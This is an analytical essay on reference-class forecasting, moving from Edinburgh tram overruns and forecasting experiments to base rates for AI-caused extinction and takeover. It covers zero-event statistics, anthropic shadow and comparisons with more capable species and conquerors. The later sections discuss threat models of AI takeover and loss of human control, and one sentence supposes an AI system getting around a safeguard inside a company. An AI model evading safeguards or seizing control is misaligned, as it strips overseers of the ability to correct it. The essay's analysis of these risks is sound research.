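By December 2007 the plan was for a longer line, from the airport through the centre to Newhaven on the coast. Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and Optimism Bias*, a chapter of the public inquiry's report, describes how the planners estimated the cost at £498 million. They listed the risks, estimated the probability and cost of each, and simulated how the risks might combine. The estimate included about £49 million for risk, which they thought had a 90% chance of being enough.

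The planners had considered a reference class in 2005, but chose one with three road projects. They then cut its recommended allowance from 44% to 24%, arguing that they were managing their risks well. Flyvbjerg and Budzier call it "an unusual assumption" that a tram would have the same risks as a road. The planners expected to spend £449 million before any allowance for risk. Adding the rail overruns to that figure gives much larger budgets.

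| Chance of staying within budget | Allowance from the rail class | Budget for the 2007 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £629 million |
| 80% | 57% | £705 million |
| 90% | 68% | £754 million |
| 95% | 80% | £808 million |

The tram opened almost three years late, and the line stopped at York Place in the city centre, well short of Newhaven. According to The Edinburgh Reporter's *Edinburgh tram inquiry report published today* (2023), the inquiry found that the reported £776.7 million left out some costs and the best estimate was £835.7 million. The shortened line therefore cost more than the 95%-confidence budget for the whole line based on the rail class.

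Flyvbjerg and Budzier, who wrote before the inquiry reached that figure, put the overrun at 52%, within the 57% that the class allowed for at 80% confidence. The reported cost is 52% above the £512 million budget at the close of contract negotiations, but that budget already included an allowance for risk. The inquiry's best estimate is 63% above the same budget. Neither percentage accounts for the missing stretch of line.

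One project in twenty should exceed the 95% level, so one expensive tram doesn't prove that the class's figures were wrong. But the highest figures were probably too low for trams. Only two or three of the 46 projects can lie above the 95% level, so very few cases determine it. Flyvbjerg and Budzier later assembled a class of 63 light-rail projects, and 6% of those overran by 143% or more.

The class was still a far better guide than the planners' own figure. Their strategy depended on finishing the design and moving pipes and cables before the main construction began, but they did neither in time. Moving the pipes and cables alone went about £50 million over budget, against a risk allowance of about £11.5 million. One of the project's managers wrote "ALARM BELLS ALL OVER THE PLACE" when an official suggested adding £25 million for design changes.

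Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that planners should adjust a class's figure only on the basis of data, such as a team's documented record of beating the average. He had never seen such an adjustment turn out to be justified. He is the method's leading advocate, but the Edinburgh case supports his view on downward adjustments. A candid inside view would have justified raising the class's estimate, because it was clear by the autumn of 2007 that the design would not be ready in time.

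### Conflicts, investments and films

Researchers need many forecasts to find out whether similar cases help in general. In the experiment Green and Armstrong published in 2007, experts predicted how eight real conflicts had ended. Green and Armstrong disguised the conflicts, described each in a page or two and offered three to six possible outcomes. In one conflict, two neighbouring countries had moved troops to their border, and the downstream country was threatening to bomb the upstream country's new dam.

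Some experts simply chose an outcome. Others first listed similar conflicts, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched each one's ending to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the most similar conflict as the forecast. The percentages below are averages across the eight conflicts.

| Basis of the forecast | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
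| Random choice | – | 28% |
| Unaided judgment | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Expert gave one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Expert gave two or more analogies | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The gain from 32% to 46% is encouraging but uncertain. Analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but most of the improvement came from two of them, the dam and a pay dispute in professional sport. Without those two, the average gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to about 5. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to methods at random, and the analogy questionnaire took more effort, so the experts who completed it may have been keener or better informed.

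The 60% figure is weaker still, because it is based on only 23 forecasts. If 14 of them were right, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 80%. Green and Armstrong also divided the experts in other ways, and those with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest. When researchers compare several subgroups, some of the differences they find will be due to chance.

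The experiment also didn't test base rates, because each forecast used only the closest case. When Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 analogies instead, using four different methods, the forecasts were right only 39% or 40% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence for finding a close match than for counting outcomes across a class. It also gives experts a reason not to overrule the analogies they have listed. In 22 instances, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies, and 25% of those forecasts were right, whereas following the analogies would have been right 45% of the time.

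In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) made a more direct comparison. They studied private-equity investors, who buy and later sell whole companies, and found that a reference class worked better than a few cases familiar to the decision maker. In a similar exercise described in McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, investors forecast the return on a current investment by tracing the steps needed to meet its targets. Their median forecast was about 50%. They then filled in a table comparing the investment with categories of similar ones, and saw that they were expecting more than double the return of the closest matches. Their forecasts were probably too optimistic, but the exercise didn't check them against what the investment went on to earn.

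For films, Lovallo and his colleagues could check forecasts against box-office revenue. Lovallo explains the design in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*. People saw only a film's poster and a description of a line or two, and rated its similarity to 40 other films. A forecaster can turn such ratings into a prediction with a weighted average:

forecast = sum of (similarity × revenue) / sum of similarities.

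Suppose the class has two films. One took $100 million and has a similarity of 8, and the other took $20 million and has a similarity of 2. The forecast is (8 × 100 + 2 × 20) / 10 = $84 million, whereas a plain average would be $60 million. Weighting by similarity is a compromise between counting every film equally and using only the closest. Lovallo and colleagues found that their version predicted revenue better than regression models, which estimate the effect of each feature of a film separately. The method suits an industry with many comparable products and a public record of what each earned. Even in the film industry, the head of one major studio told McKinsey's researchers that he typically used one comparable film and had never used more than two.

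### Training forecasters to use comparison classes

Questions in the IARPA tournaments were closer to those people ask about AI, because many concerned political events that critics called unique. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years in which the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not. The training took less than an hour. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were better than the others' by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years.

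Random assignment makes it likely that the training caused the gains, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of teaching comparison classes (the tournament's name for reference classes). The course also covered averaging different estimates, using statistical models and avoiding common biases, and in later years included advice on political analysis. In the first year, a separate group had no lesson on comparison classes and instead learned to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. That group improved by 11%, about as much as the group that had the lesson.

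In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used in each forecast. Using comparison classes had the strongest association with accuracy. Forecasts that used them had a mean score of 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all forecasts that used any principle (lower is better). However, the forecasters chose when to use a comparison class, and those who did may be better forecasters for other reasons.

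Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, call this evidence "far from decisive", because people often misreport how they reached a judgment. They trained a program to recognise comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. When asked whether North Korea would launch a missile, for example, one forecaster used a comparison class by noting that the last such launch had been in 2017, while another did not, and wrote about Kim Jong Un's wish for attention.

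Forecasters whose explanations scored higher on this measure were more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 people in a 2019 tournament and 0.32 in the Good Judgment Project's data, so the measure accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy in the first case and 10% in the second. The program's scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with the boxes that forecasters had ticked. The program also relied on words such as "year", "average" and "last", so it may partly have picked out people who wrote longer or more numerical explanations, although length alone predicted accuracy less well than the program's scores did. These results are correlations, and no tournament study has compared people who learned only about comparison classes with people who learned nothing.

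### Prompting language models

Researchers can test a single piece of advice more easily with language models, because they can change one instruction and leave everything else the same. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 questions about events that would be settled by the end of 2024. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variations. In one, they told the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the details of the case, and in another, to consider several reference classes.

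The first of these instructions improved the average Brier score by 0.011, and a similar one that asked how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases improved it by 0.014. These gains are small, given that the models' scores were mostly between 0.21 and 0.23. They were statistically significant only in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and between models. Asking for several reference classes improved the score by 0.004, which was not significant in either analysis. An instruction to reason in a Bayesian way, by updating a starting probability on evidence, worsened the score by 0.030. In a second experiment with two more models, longer prompts that combined the most promising instructions gave no reliable improvement.

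All six models date from 2024, and today's models are far more capable, so the results may no longer hold. The results also don't show that base rates are useless to a model. The model may already have been using them without being prompted to, or it may have produced the wrong rate when asked for one.

### From these studies to unprecedented events

Researchers could check the answers in all of these studies, usually quite soon. Questions in the 2019 tournament were open for an average of 97 days. The longest forecasts with a known outcome are in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which examined predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not on every topic. This suggests some long-range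 forecasting is possible, but several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, so those forecasters had precedents to work from.

Even supporters of the outside view make an exception for events without precedents. *Looking Outside*, in strategy+business, summarises a paper that recommends the method for most large projects because they use technology that others have tried elsewhere. The paper gives "new and unfamiliar technologies" as an example of where precedents are hard to find.

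*The Outside View's Domain*, a fictional dialogue, makes a stronger objection. One character tells Plato that Kahneman generalised over cases almost as alike as flips of the same coin, whereas Plato is generalising from one process to another with a different mechanism. Plato replies that pointing out the difference is just another inside view, and so inferior. The coin comparison overstates how alike Kahneman's cases were, since even light-rail projects range from mild overruns to ruinous ones. But Plato's reply is a bad one, because if nobody may mention a difference between the class and the new case, no class can ever be wrong. Success in forecasting trams and films also can't show that the outcomes in a class proposed for AI arise from the same causes as AI's would.

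Testing the class on held-out members also can't show whether it predicts well if none of them had the outcome. Suppose a forecaster holds out 100 past technologies, none of which caused a catastrophe. The chance of that record was about 90% if each technology had a 0.1% risk, and about 37% if each had a 1% risk. The record is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely under the lower rate, although the two rates differ by a factor of ten.

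The evidence applies best to the parts of AI risk that resemble the cases studied. AI companies plan projects with budgets and deadlines, and their staff are presumably as prone to optimism as Edinburgh's planners were. If a company expects to finish a safeguard before the system that needs it, the record of late projects is a good reason to doubt the schedule. That record can help a forecaster estimate how late the safeguard will be, but not how likely the delay is to lead to catastrophe.

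## Estimating the rate of an outcome that has never occurred

No invention has wiped out humanity, so the base rate of extinction among past inventions is zero. That doesn't mean the next invention carries no risk, just as a new airliner that has never crashed could still crash. A forecaster needs a way to estimate the probability, or at least an upper limit on it, from a record with no events. For extinction, she also has to consider whether anyone could have survived to observe a different record.

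### Zero events in *n* cases

Medical researchers face this problem whenever a drug trial records no cases of a serious side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them not to conclude that the drug is harmless. They should ask how thoroughly the trial looked for the side effect, how many patients it followed, and for how long. They can then work out which rates are too high to fit the result.

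If each patient independently has a probability *p* of the side effect, the chance that all *n* patients escape it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. With 1,000 patients and no events, the limit is 0.3%. The same review recommends the rule only for samples of more than 30. Researchers can replace 0.05 to get a different level of confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* suggests that this may matter for small early trials.

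The true rate may be far below the upper limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. Drug regulators nevertheless use the limit, 3/*n*, to assign a frequency to side effects that are discovered only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make some side effects look more common than they are. For example, suppose a trial of 1,000 patients has one case of liver failure and no strokes. The observed rate of liver failure is 1 in 1,000, but the rule gives strokes a rate of 3 in 1,000.

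To get a single estimate, the forecaster has to say what she believed before she saw the data. Laplace treated every rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable at the start. After *n* cases without the event, each rate *p* has a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the weighted average is

∫*p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Laplace applied this reasoning to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He then pointed out that anyone who understands why it rises should be much more confident than the formula allows.

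The twentieth-century statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting point, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. His estimate after *n* cases without the event is 0.5/(*n* + 1).

Both estimates are versions of the chemical plant formula, which added *m* imaginary cases with a broad rate to the real ones. Laplace's uses two imaginary cases and Jeffreys's uses one, both with a broad rate of 50%. A forecaster who applies either estimate to extinction therefore starts by assuming that a new invention has a 50% chance of killing everyone, then adjusts that figure using the record.

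### Counting threatening inventions

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff applied Jeffreys's formula to inventions that people might reasonably have feared would cause extinction. He went through a timeline of historic inventions, picked out those he could imagine causing a catastrophe on that scale, and grouped them into fairly distinct categories. For a third count, he used the share of today's emerging technologies that face plausible claims of extinction risk to estimate how many past technologies he would have found threatening.

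Using the three counts, he estimated the risk of extinction within 50 years of an invention at 0.61%, 5.0% and 6.33%. The formula is equivalent to 1/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of cases, so these figures correspond to about 81 inventions, 9 categories and 6.9 inventions. The table below rounds 6.9 to 7.

| What he counted | *n* | Jeffreys estimate | Laplace estimate | 95% upper limit | 3/*n* |
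|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single inventions | 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Categories of invention | 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 28% | 33% |
| Inventions, by today's share | 7 | 6.3% | 11% | 35% | 43% |

The rule of three is accurate for 81 cases but inaccurate for seven, where it gives 43% instead of 35%. For two cases, it would give 150%.

All three rows are based on the same history, in which no invention caused extinction. The estimates differ by a factor of ten because Freitas-Groff divided that history into different numbers of cases. Much of the gap closes if the forecaster counts AI the way she counted past inventions. An average category in his data contains nine inventions. If AI also consists of nine inventions, each with a 0.61% risk, the total risk is about 5%, the same as for one category. The 0.61% figure applies to AI only if all of AI counts as one invention.

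The formulas also assume that the cases are independent, and inventions in one category often aren't. The same decades of peace between nuclear powers kept both the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb from destroying the world. Counting them as two successes exaggerates the evidence, but counting all weapons as one case would discard some of it. An invention also has to be at least 50 years old before it can count as harmless for 50 years. For extinction within ten years, Freitas-Groff's first estimate implies about 91 inventions instead of 81, presumably because ten of them are too recent for the longer test.

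The starting rate matters even more than the count. *Extinction of the human species* explains that humans are hard to wipe out because a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone in all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. A forecaster who finds this convincing might start from 0.1% instead of 50%, still giving her starting rate the weight of one case. Her estimate then falls from 0.61% to 0.0012% with 81 inventions, and from 6.3% to 0.013% with seven. Both estimates fall by a factor of 500, and she can't use the record of inventions to determine which starting rate is right.

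Freitas-Groff expects his estimates to be too high for a similar reason. They ignore everything else people know about human survival, so he suggests perhaps treating them as an upper bound. Whether technology is a suitable class for AI is a separate question.

### Whether survival counts as evidence

Nobody can survive to record a human extinction, so every forecaster will find zero past extinctions, however dangerous inventions are. These calculations treat that zero as an observation that could have turned out differently.

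Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people underestimate natural risks because nobody would exist to find certain events in their past. They call this range of possible events the "anthropic shadow". In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it.

If 1,000 planets were in this situation, 500 would have an eruption and 500 would not. The inhabitants would survive on only 50 of the planets with eruptions. Of the 550 planets that still had inhabitants, 50 (9.1%) would have had an eruption, but the real chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. The deadlier the eruption, the larger the gap. For an event nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history.

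Their argument applies to hazards that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors and whose frequency people estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as asteroid craters. Nobody could find a crater from a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, so the absence of such a crater doesn't show that these asteroids are rare.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the arithmetic is correct but is used to answer the wrong question. The 5.5 figure is what survivors will tend to see if the true rate is 50%, but they need to know how probable each true rate is, given what they see.

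Suppose the inhabitants of a planet look back over 11 million years and find one eruption, which they had a 10% chance of surviving. Their record supports an eruption rate of 1 in 11 per million years much better than the 50% they would get by multiplying that rate by 5.5 to correct for their survival. The chance of exactly one eruption in 11 periods of a million years is 39% if the rate is 1 in 11 and 0.5% if it is 50%, so the record is about 72 times as probable under the lower rate. Their survival doesn't change this ratio, because they had the same 10% chance of surviving the one eruption under either rate.

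The survivors' luck does not mislead anyone here, because few planets with the higher rate have survivors. After 11 million years, only about 1 in 700 of those planets would still have inhabitants, compared with 39% of the planets with the lower rate. In Thomas's terms, long survival is evidence that dangerous events are rare, and ignoring this evidence is a form of base-rate neglect.

A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that survivors should take their own existence for granted before they look at the record. Thomas answers by imagining an observer on Mars, whose existence doesn't depend on what happens on Earth. She sees that life on Earth has lasted a long time and reasonably infers that fatal eruptions there are rare. A person on Earth can have the same information about Earth's history. The only difference is that he knows he is the one on Earth, and Thomas sees no reason why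 this should change the estimate.

Thomas concedes that part of the argument is controversial. Some philosophers think a person should first consider how many observers would exist under each hypothesis, which can change what she infers from ordinary chances. Thomas prefers to keep ordinary reasoning about chances and accept whatever follows for someone who has no idea who or where she is.

His position is more plausible than the alternative for inventions. If survival were no evidence, a forecaster who started with Jeffreys's 50% would have to stay at 50% after 81 harmless inventions, or even a million. Treating survival as evidence lets her use the estimates in the table, though they have other weaknesses.

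The problem is also much smaller for outcomes that leave witnesses. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a catastrophe could kill billions of people and still fall short of extinction. Survivors could record an event that killed 10% of humanity, so the fact that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe on that scale counts as evidence on any view. The evidence is weak because few AI systems have been capable of causing one.

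### Two hundred thousand years without an extinction

The best-known estimate based on human survival is in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which sets an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, given that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The paper assumes a constant rate *μ*, so the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−*μt*). This is the calculation for zero events in *n* cases, with years as the cases.

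If the annual risk of extinction had been 1 in 87,000, humans would have had about a 10% chance of surviving this long. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. The rule of three, which corresponds to a 5% chance, gives an annual risk of 1 in 67,000. A longer history of survival lowers the upper limit on the risk.

| Starting point | Years of survival | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
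|---|---|---|---|
| Human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Human fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Years are a better unit than inventions because a limit per year is easy to convert to other periods. A forecaster who counts 2,000 centuries instead of 200,000 years gets a limit about 100 times as high, but it applies to a period 100 times as long, so the two roughly agree. Converting a limit per invention into one for AI as a whole would require knowing how many inventions there will be in AI, which nobody knows.

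The survival problem arises here too. Humans couldn't have dated fossils until they had developed language, writing and science. If that development always takes a very long time, anyone able to do the calculation will find that their species has a long history, even if most human-like species go extinct early. To try to measure this effect, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues built four models of how long the development takes.

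In the simplest model, the decisive step happens by chance at a constant rate. Even if that rate is extremely low, the limit of 1 in 87,000 rises only to about 1 in 53,000. This is because, in a very dangerous world, almost every species that developed science would have done so unusually early and would look back on a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of a safe world.

The limit fails only if science takes a nearly fixed period of about 200,000 years to develop, with almost no chance of developing sooner. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thinks no correction was needed, since a long period of development is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, even if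 humans could not have developed faster.

Thomas makes the same criticism of *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), in which Tegmark and Bostrom studied cosmic events that could destroy whole regions of space. They did not count survival as evidence and instead used the date Earth formed. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before one occurred, but Earth formed fairly late. From this they estimated that the typical interval between events is at least 2.5 billion years, at 95% confidence. Thomas's simpler calculation from survival gives at least 4.5 billion, so in this case the disagreement changes the answer by less than a factor of two.

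Other species also provide evidence about natural extinction, and human survival can't have distorted it. Fossils suggest that typical mammal species die out at a rate of no more than about 1.8 per million years. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Both figures are consistent with the limit.

The main assumption is that the risk has not risen. This is reasonable for asteroids and supernovae, whose frequency doesn't depend on what people have built, but not for new dangers. Surviving 81 years with nuclear weapons rules out, on its own, only a yearly extinction risk above 3.6%. Surviving the four years since ChatGPT's release rules out only a yearly risk above 53%. The other 200,000 years of human history contained no advanced AI, so they provide no direct evidence about how dangerous it is.

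Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to show how far a new risk could exceed the old limit. President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, his lower figure still implies a risk of 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times the limit of 1 in 14,000. They conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that this comparison is much more speculative.

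Humanity's survival so far doesn't show that the yearly risk from AI is below 1 in 87,000. That survival record covers 200,000 years of asteroids, volcanoes and natural disease, which are the wrong reference class for AI.

### From small asteroids to large ones

Forecasters can sometimes use the rates of smaller events to estimate the rate of a larger event of the same kind that nobody has seen. Asteroid impacts are the standard example, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains why the method works for them.

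The estimate starts with the thousands of small impacts that people have observed, which give the frequency at each of the smaller sizes. The next step is to relate size to frequency. In the figures that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected, an asteroid at least 1 kilometre across strikes Earth about once every 500,000 years, and one at least 5 kilometres across about once every 6 million. Impacts at five times the minimum width are therefore about a twelfth as frequent. One physical reason to expect a regular pattern is that collisions in space keep breaking large asteroids into smaller ones.

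The last step is to find how large an impact must be to threaten everyone. Scientists can calculate an impact's energy from the asteroid's mass and speed, and they can also calculate how much dust it would throw up. Impacts that would seriously disrupt photosynthesis, and so the food supply, occur about once every 15 million years. The yearly chance is therefore about 1 in 15 million, even though nobody has witnessed such an impact.

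Researchers can also check the result against telescope surveys of asteroids. Ćirković and colleagues note that these surveys now matter more than craters for estimating the danger. The survival problem doesn't affect the survey counts, because an asteroid still in orbit hasn't killed anyone.

Extrapolation can go badly wrong even in geology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite two estimates of how often volcanoes eject at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, once every 1.1 million years and once every 17,000 years, which differ by a factor of 65. The higher frequency exceeds their upper limit on the rate of human extinction, but the two are consistent because humans have survived such eruptions. The frequency of a hazard is of little use in estimating extinction risk unless we also know how severe it must be to cause extinction.

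### Deaths in the AI Incident Database

Freitas-Groff tried the same kind of extrapolation with AI. He used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI systems, with incidents dating back to 1982. He found no more than a few dozen incidents in which AI had killed people, and thought the most reasonable count was below ten. He then fitted several statistical curves to the number of deaths and used them to estimate the chance of an incident that killed 8 billion people.

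The normal and lognormal curves gave a yearly chance of effectively zero. The Pareto curve, which treats very large events as rare but much more likely than the other two do, gave a chance between about 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a goodness-of-fit test. Freitas-Groff calls this class uninformative about extinction and says the extrapolations deserve great scepticism.

A Pareto curve shows why so few deaths can't settle the rate of an outcome that has never occurred. In its simplest form, the share of fatal incidents that kill at least *x* people is *x*^(−*a*), where the exponent *a* determines how quickly incidents become rarer as their size increases. Suppose one of ten fatal incidents killed ten or more people.

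| Exponent *a* | Share of fatal incidents that kill at least 10 | Chance of exactly one such incident in ten | Chance that a fatal incident kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 1 in 90,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 39% | 1 in 8 billion |
| 1.5 | 3% | 24% | 1 in 700 trillion |

An exponent of 1 fits the ten incidents best, but it makes them only about four times as probable as an exponent of 0.5 does. The chance of 8 billion deaths, however, is about 90,000 times higher with 0.5 than with 1. The data also don't show that the deaths follow a Pareto curve.

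The result also depends on what the forecaster counts. Freitas-Groff's lowest Pareto estimate counts only people whom AI killed directly. Adding indirect deaths and people repressed with the help of AI makes the estimate more than four times as high. It is often hard to say whether AI caused a death. A driver who trusts a faulty driver-assistance system may be partly to blame for a fatal crash, and a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot may have had several causes.

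The choice of unit is a problem again when he estimates the rate of "critical" incidents, a category that includes serious disruption on a national scale and many deaths or near-deaths. Of all AI companies founded since 1982, 0.03% had a critical incident on record, compared with 11% of major AI companies. An estimate of how likely the next AI company is to cause a critical incident can therefore vary by a factor of more than 300, depending on which group is used as the reference class.

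The database depends largely on what journalists cover and people submit. A fatal car crash usually reaches the news, while an AI system that gets around a safeguard inside a company may never do so, even if it is far more relevant to the risk of an AI takeover. More reports in a given year can mean more harm, wider use of AI or closer attention from the press. Astronomers also miss small asteroids, but they can use the sensitivity of their telescopes to estimate how many, whereas nobody has a comparable measure for AI incidents.

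Adding the incidents of 2025 and 2026 to the list gives more cases but combines systems with very different abilities in one distribution. The asteroids that strike in the next century will come from much the same population as those that struck in the last, but AI systems change from year to year. For this reason, Freitas-Groff expects extrapolations from current systems to be too low, even if the curves were right.

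The most serious difference is in the causes. A large asteroid does damage in much the same way as a small one, with more energy, but an AI takeover would not be a larger version of a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, or the sum of many such crashes. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the main unknowns are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it, which depend on technology and governance rather than on a physical system. There is also no known threshold of capability or damage above which an AI incident would become a catastrophe.

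Anyone who proposes a curve relating the frequency of AI incidents to their death tolls can still test part of it, by fitting it to incidents that killed fewer than ten people and predicting how many killed ten or more. With only a handful of deadly incidents to test against, nearly any curve will pass. If the record grows, a curve that passes will be of some use in forecasting accidents that kill dozens or hundreds of people, but not one that kills 8 billion.

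## Comparing AI with more capable species and with conquerors

People who worry about an AI takeover often draw comparisons from outside AI's own history, most commonly with the rise of humans. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends mainly on what people decide about forests, hunting and conservation. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who attributes this power to the human brain's distinctive abilities. Bostrom argues that if machines surpassed people in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way.

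The comparison with gorillas supports a worry about AI takeover more directly than a worry about extinction, because gorillas depend on people but still exist. Even as an argument about control, it is "suggestive, but far from airtight", according to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Intelligence may seldom bring control over other species, or it may do so only above a level that chimpanzees never reached. A forecaster who wants a base rate has to choose between these explanations.

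### Extinctions after a more capable species arrives

Freitas-Groff turned the comparison into a reference class by asking what share of other species die out when a newly capable one appears. His estimates for the first 50 years of superhuman AI range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted mean of 6.69% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524%. The geometric mean is lower because it averages orders of magnitude, so very small estimates pull it down a long way. (A more detailed part of the same document gives 8.24% and 0.907%.)

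Most of the spread comes from choosing which species to count as potential victims and how many species to count as newly capable. The table gives his figures before any adjustment for time.

| Potential victims | Humans as the only case | Average over great apes | Average over all primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genera of large animals | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Species of large animals | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
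| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The figures in the first column vary by a factor of about four, depending on which victims are counted. The top three figures cover extinctions that followed the spread of humans between about 40,000 and 4,000 years ago. They rely on timing, so they include any species that a changing climate would have killed anyway. The 16% is a forecast based on the current status of living mammals.

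It's unclear which row suits humanity. Large animals died out at a high rate, probably in part because they breed slowly, as humans do. But humans, unlike mammoths, number 8 billion and live in almost every climate on Earth.

The choice of column matters far more. Freitas-Groff knows of no other primate whose arrival drove another species extinct, although many primates use tools and have large frontal lobes. He therefore divided the human figures by eight, the number of great ape species, or by 450, the number of primate species. For genera, he divided by 4 or 72. Dividing by 450 gives a lemur as much weight as a human. That is reasonable if a forecaster thinks humans became dominant through an unusual combination of hands, social life and luck. If dominance requires only enough intelligence to accumulate knowledge over generations, lemurs are irrelevant, because an AI more capable than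 humans would have that intelligence.

Many people argue that AI is risky because almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to acquire resources and protect itself. Freitas-Groff notes that this should apply to intelligent animals too. The long record of other primates that left their neighbours alone counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which more intelligence always means more danger to others.

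He also included mammals that people introduced to islands. These animals are not especially intelligent, but they have abilities that the local birds have never faced. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no measurable effect, which explains the 0 in his range. This part of the class comes closest to providing a true frequency because it contains many separate arrivals, but it is also the part that least resembles superhuman AI.

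Other early human species might be a closer match, because they competed with *Homo sapiens* for much the same food and shelter. Scientists have named about 18 species in the genus *Homo*, and Neanderthals are the likeliest to have died out because of *Homo sapiens*. Counting only that extinction gives a rate of one in 18, or about 6%. But many of the 18 disappeared before *Homo sapiens* existed. Several others were still alive when our species appeared, and all of them have since died out, so the rate among contemporaries would be 100% if *Homo sapiens* caused every extinction. Climate change may explain many of these extinctions, and Neanderthals partly merged with *Homo sapiens* by interbreeding. With so few species, the estimated rate could be almost any number, depending on which species are included and what is assumed to have caused their extinctions.

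Humans did their damage over thousands of years, so Freitas-Groff then had to decide how much of it AI could do in 50. If AI moved at the pace of a biological species, the human-based rates would fall to about zero. If the pace depended on computation, AI might do as much computation in 50 years as all humans had done by the time of the extinctions, and the full rates would apply. He gave weight to both possibilities, which lowered the mean from 8.91% over AI's whole lifetime to 6.69% over 50 years. The extinction record can't show which pace is right, so part of this base rate is a forecast about AI.

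### What humans took from other species

For takeover, Freitas-Groff estimated the share of available resources that a newly capable species captures. His 50-year figures run from almost zero to 50%, with a weighted mean of 5.99% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.0141%. The estimate again depends heavily on which resource is measured. People use about half of the world's land but only 15% of its surface including the sea. Humans and the animals they have domesticated make up 4% of animal biomass, while humans and everything they have domesticated make up 0.016% of all biomass. Switching from land to total biomass lowers the estimate by a factor of about 3,000.

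A share of resources is also different from a probability. An expected share of 6% could mean that AI is certain to control 6% of everything, or that it has a 6% chance of controlling everything and will otherwise control nothing. Only the second case includes a takeover. Land area also doesn't measure who makes the decisions, since a government could clear a gorilla forest next year even if nobody uses that forest today. These figures are therefore a poor guide to the loss of control that Bostrom described.

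### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Conquest is a closer match for AI takeover, because conquerors set out to gain control. Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three men who gained control with very small forces.

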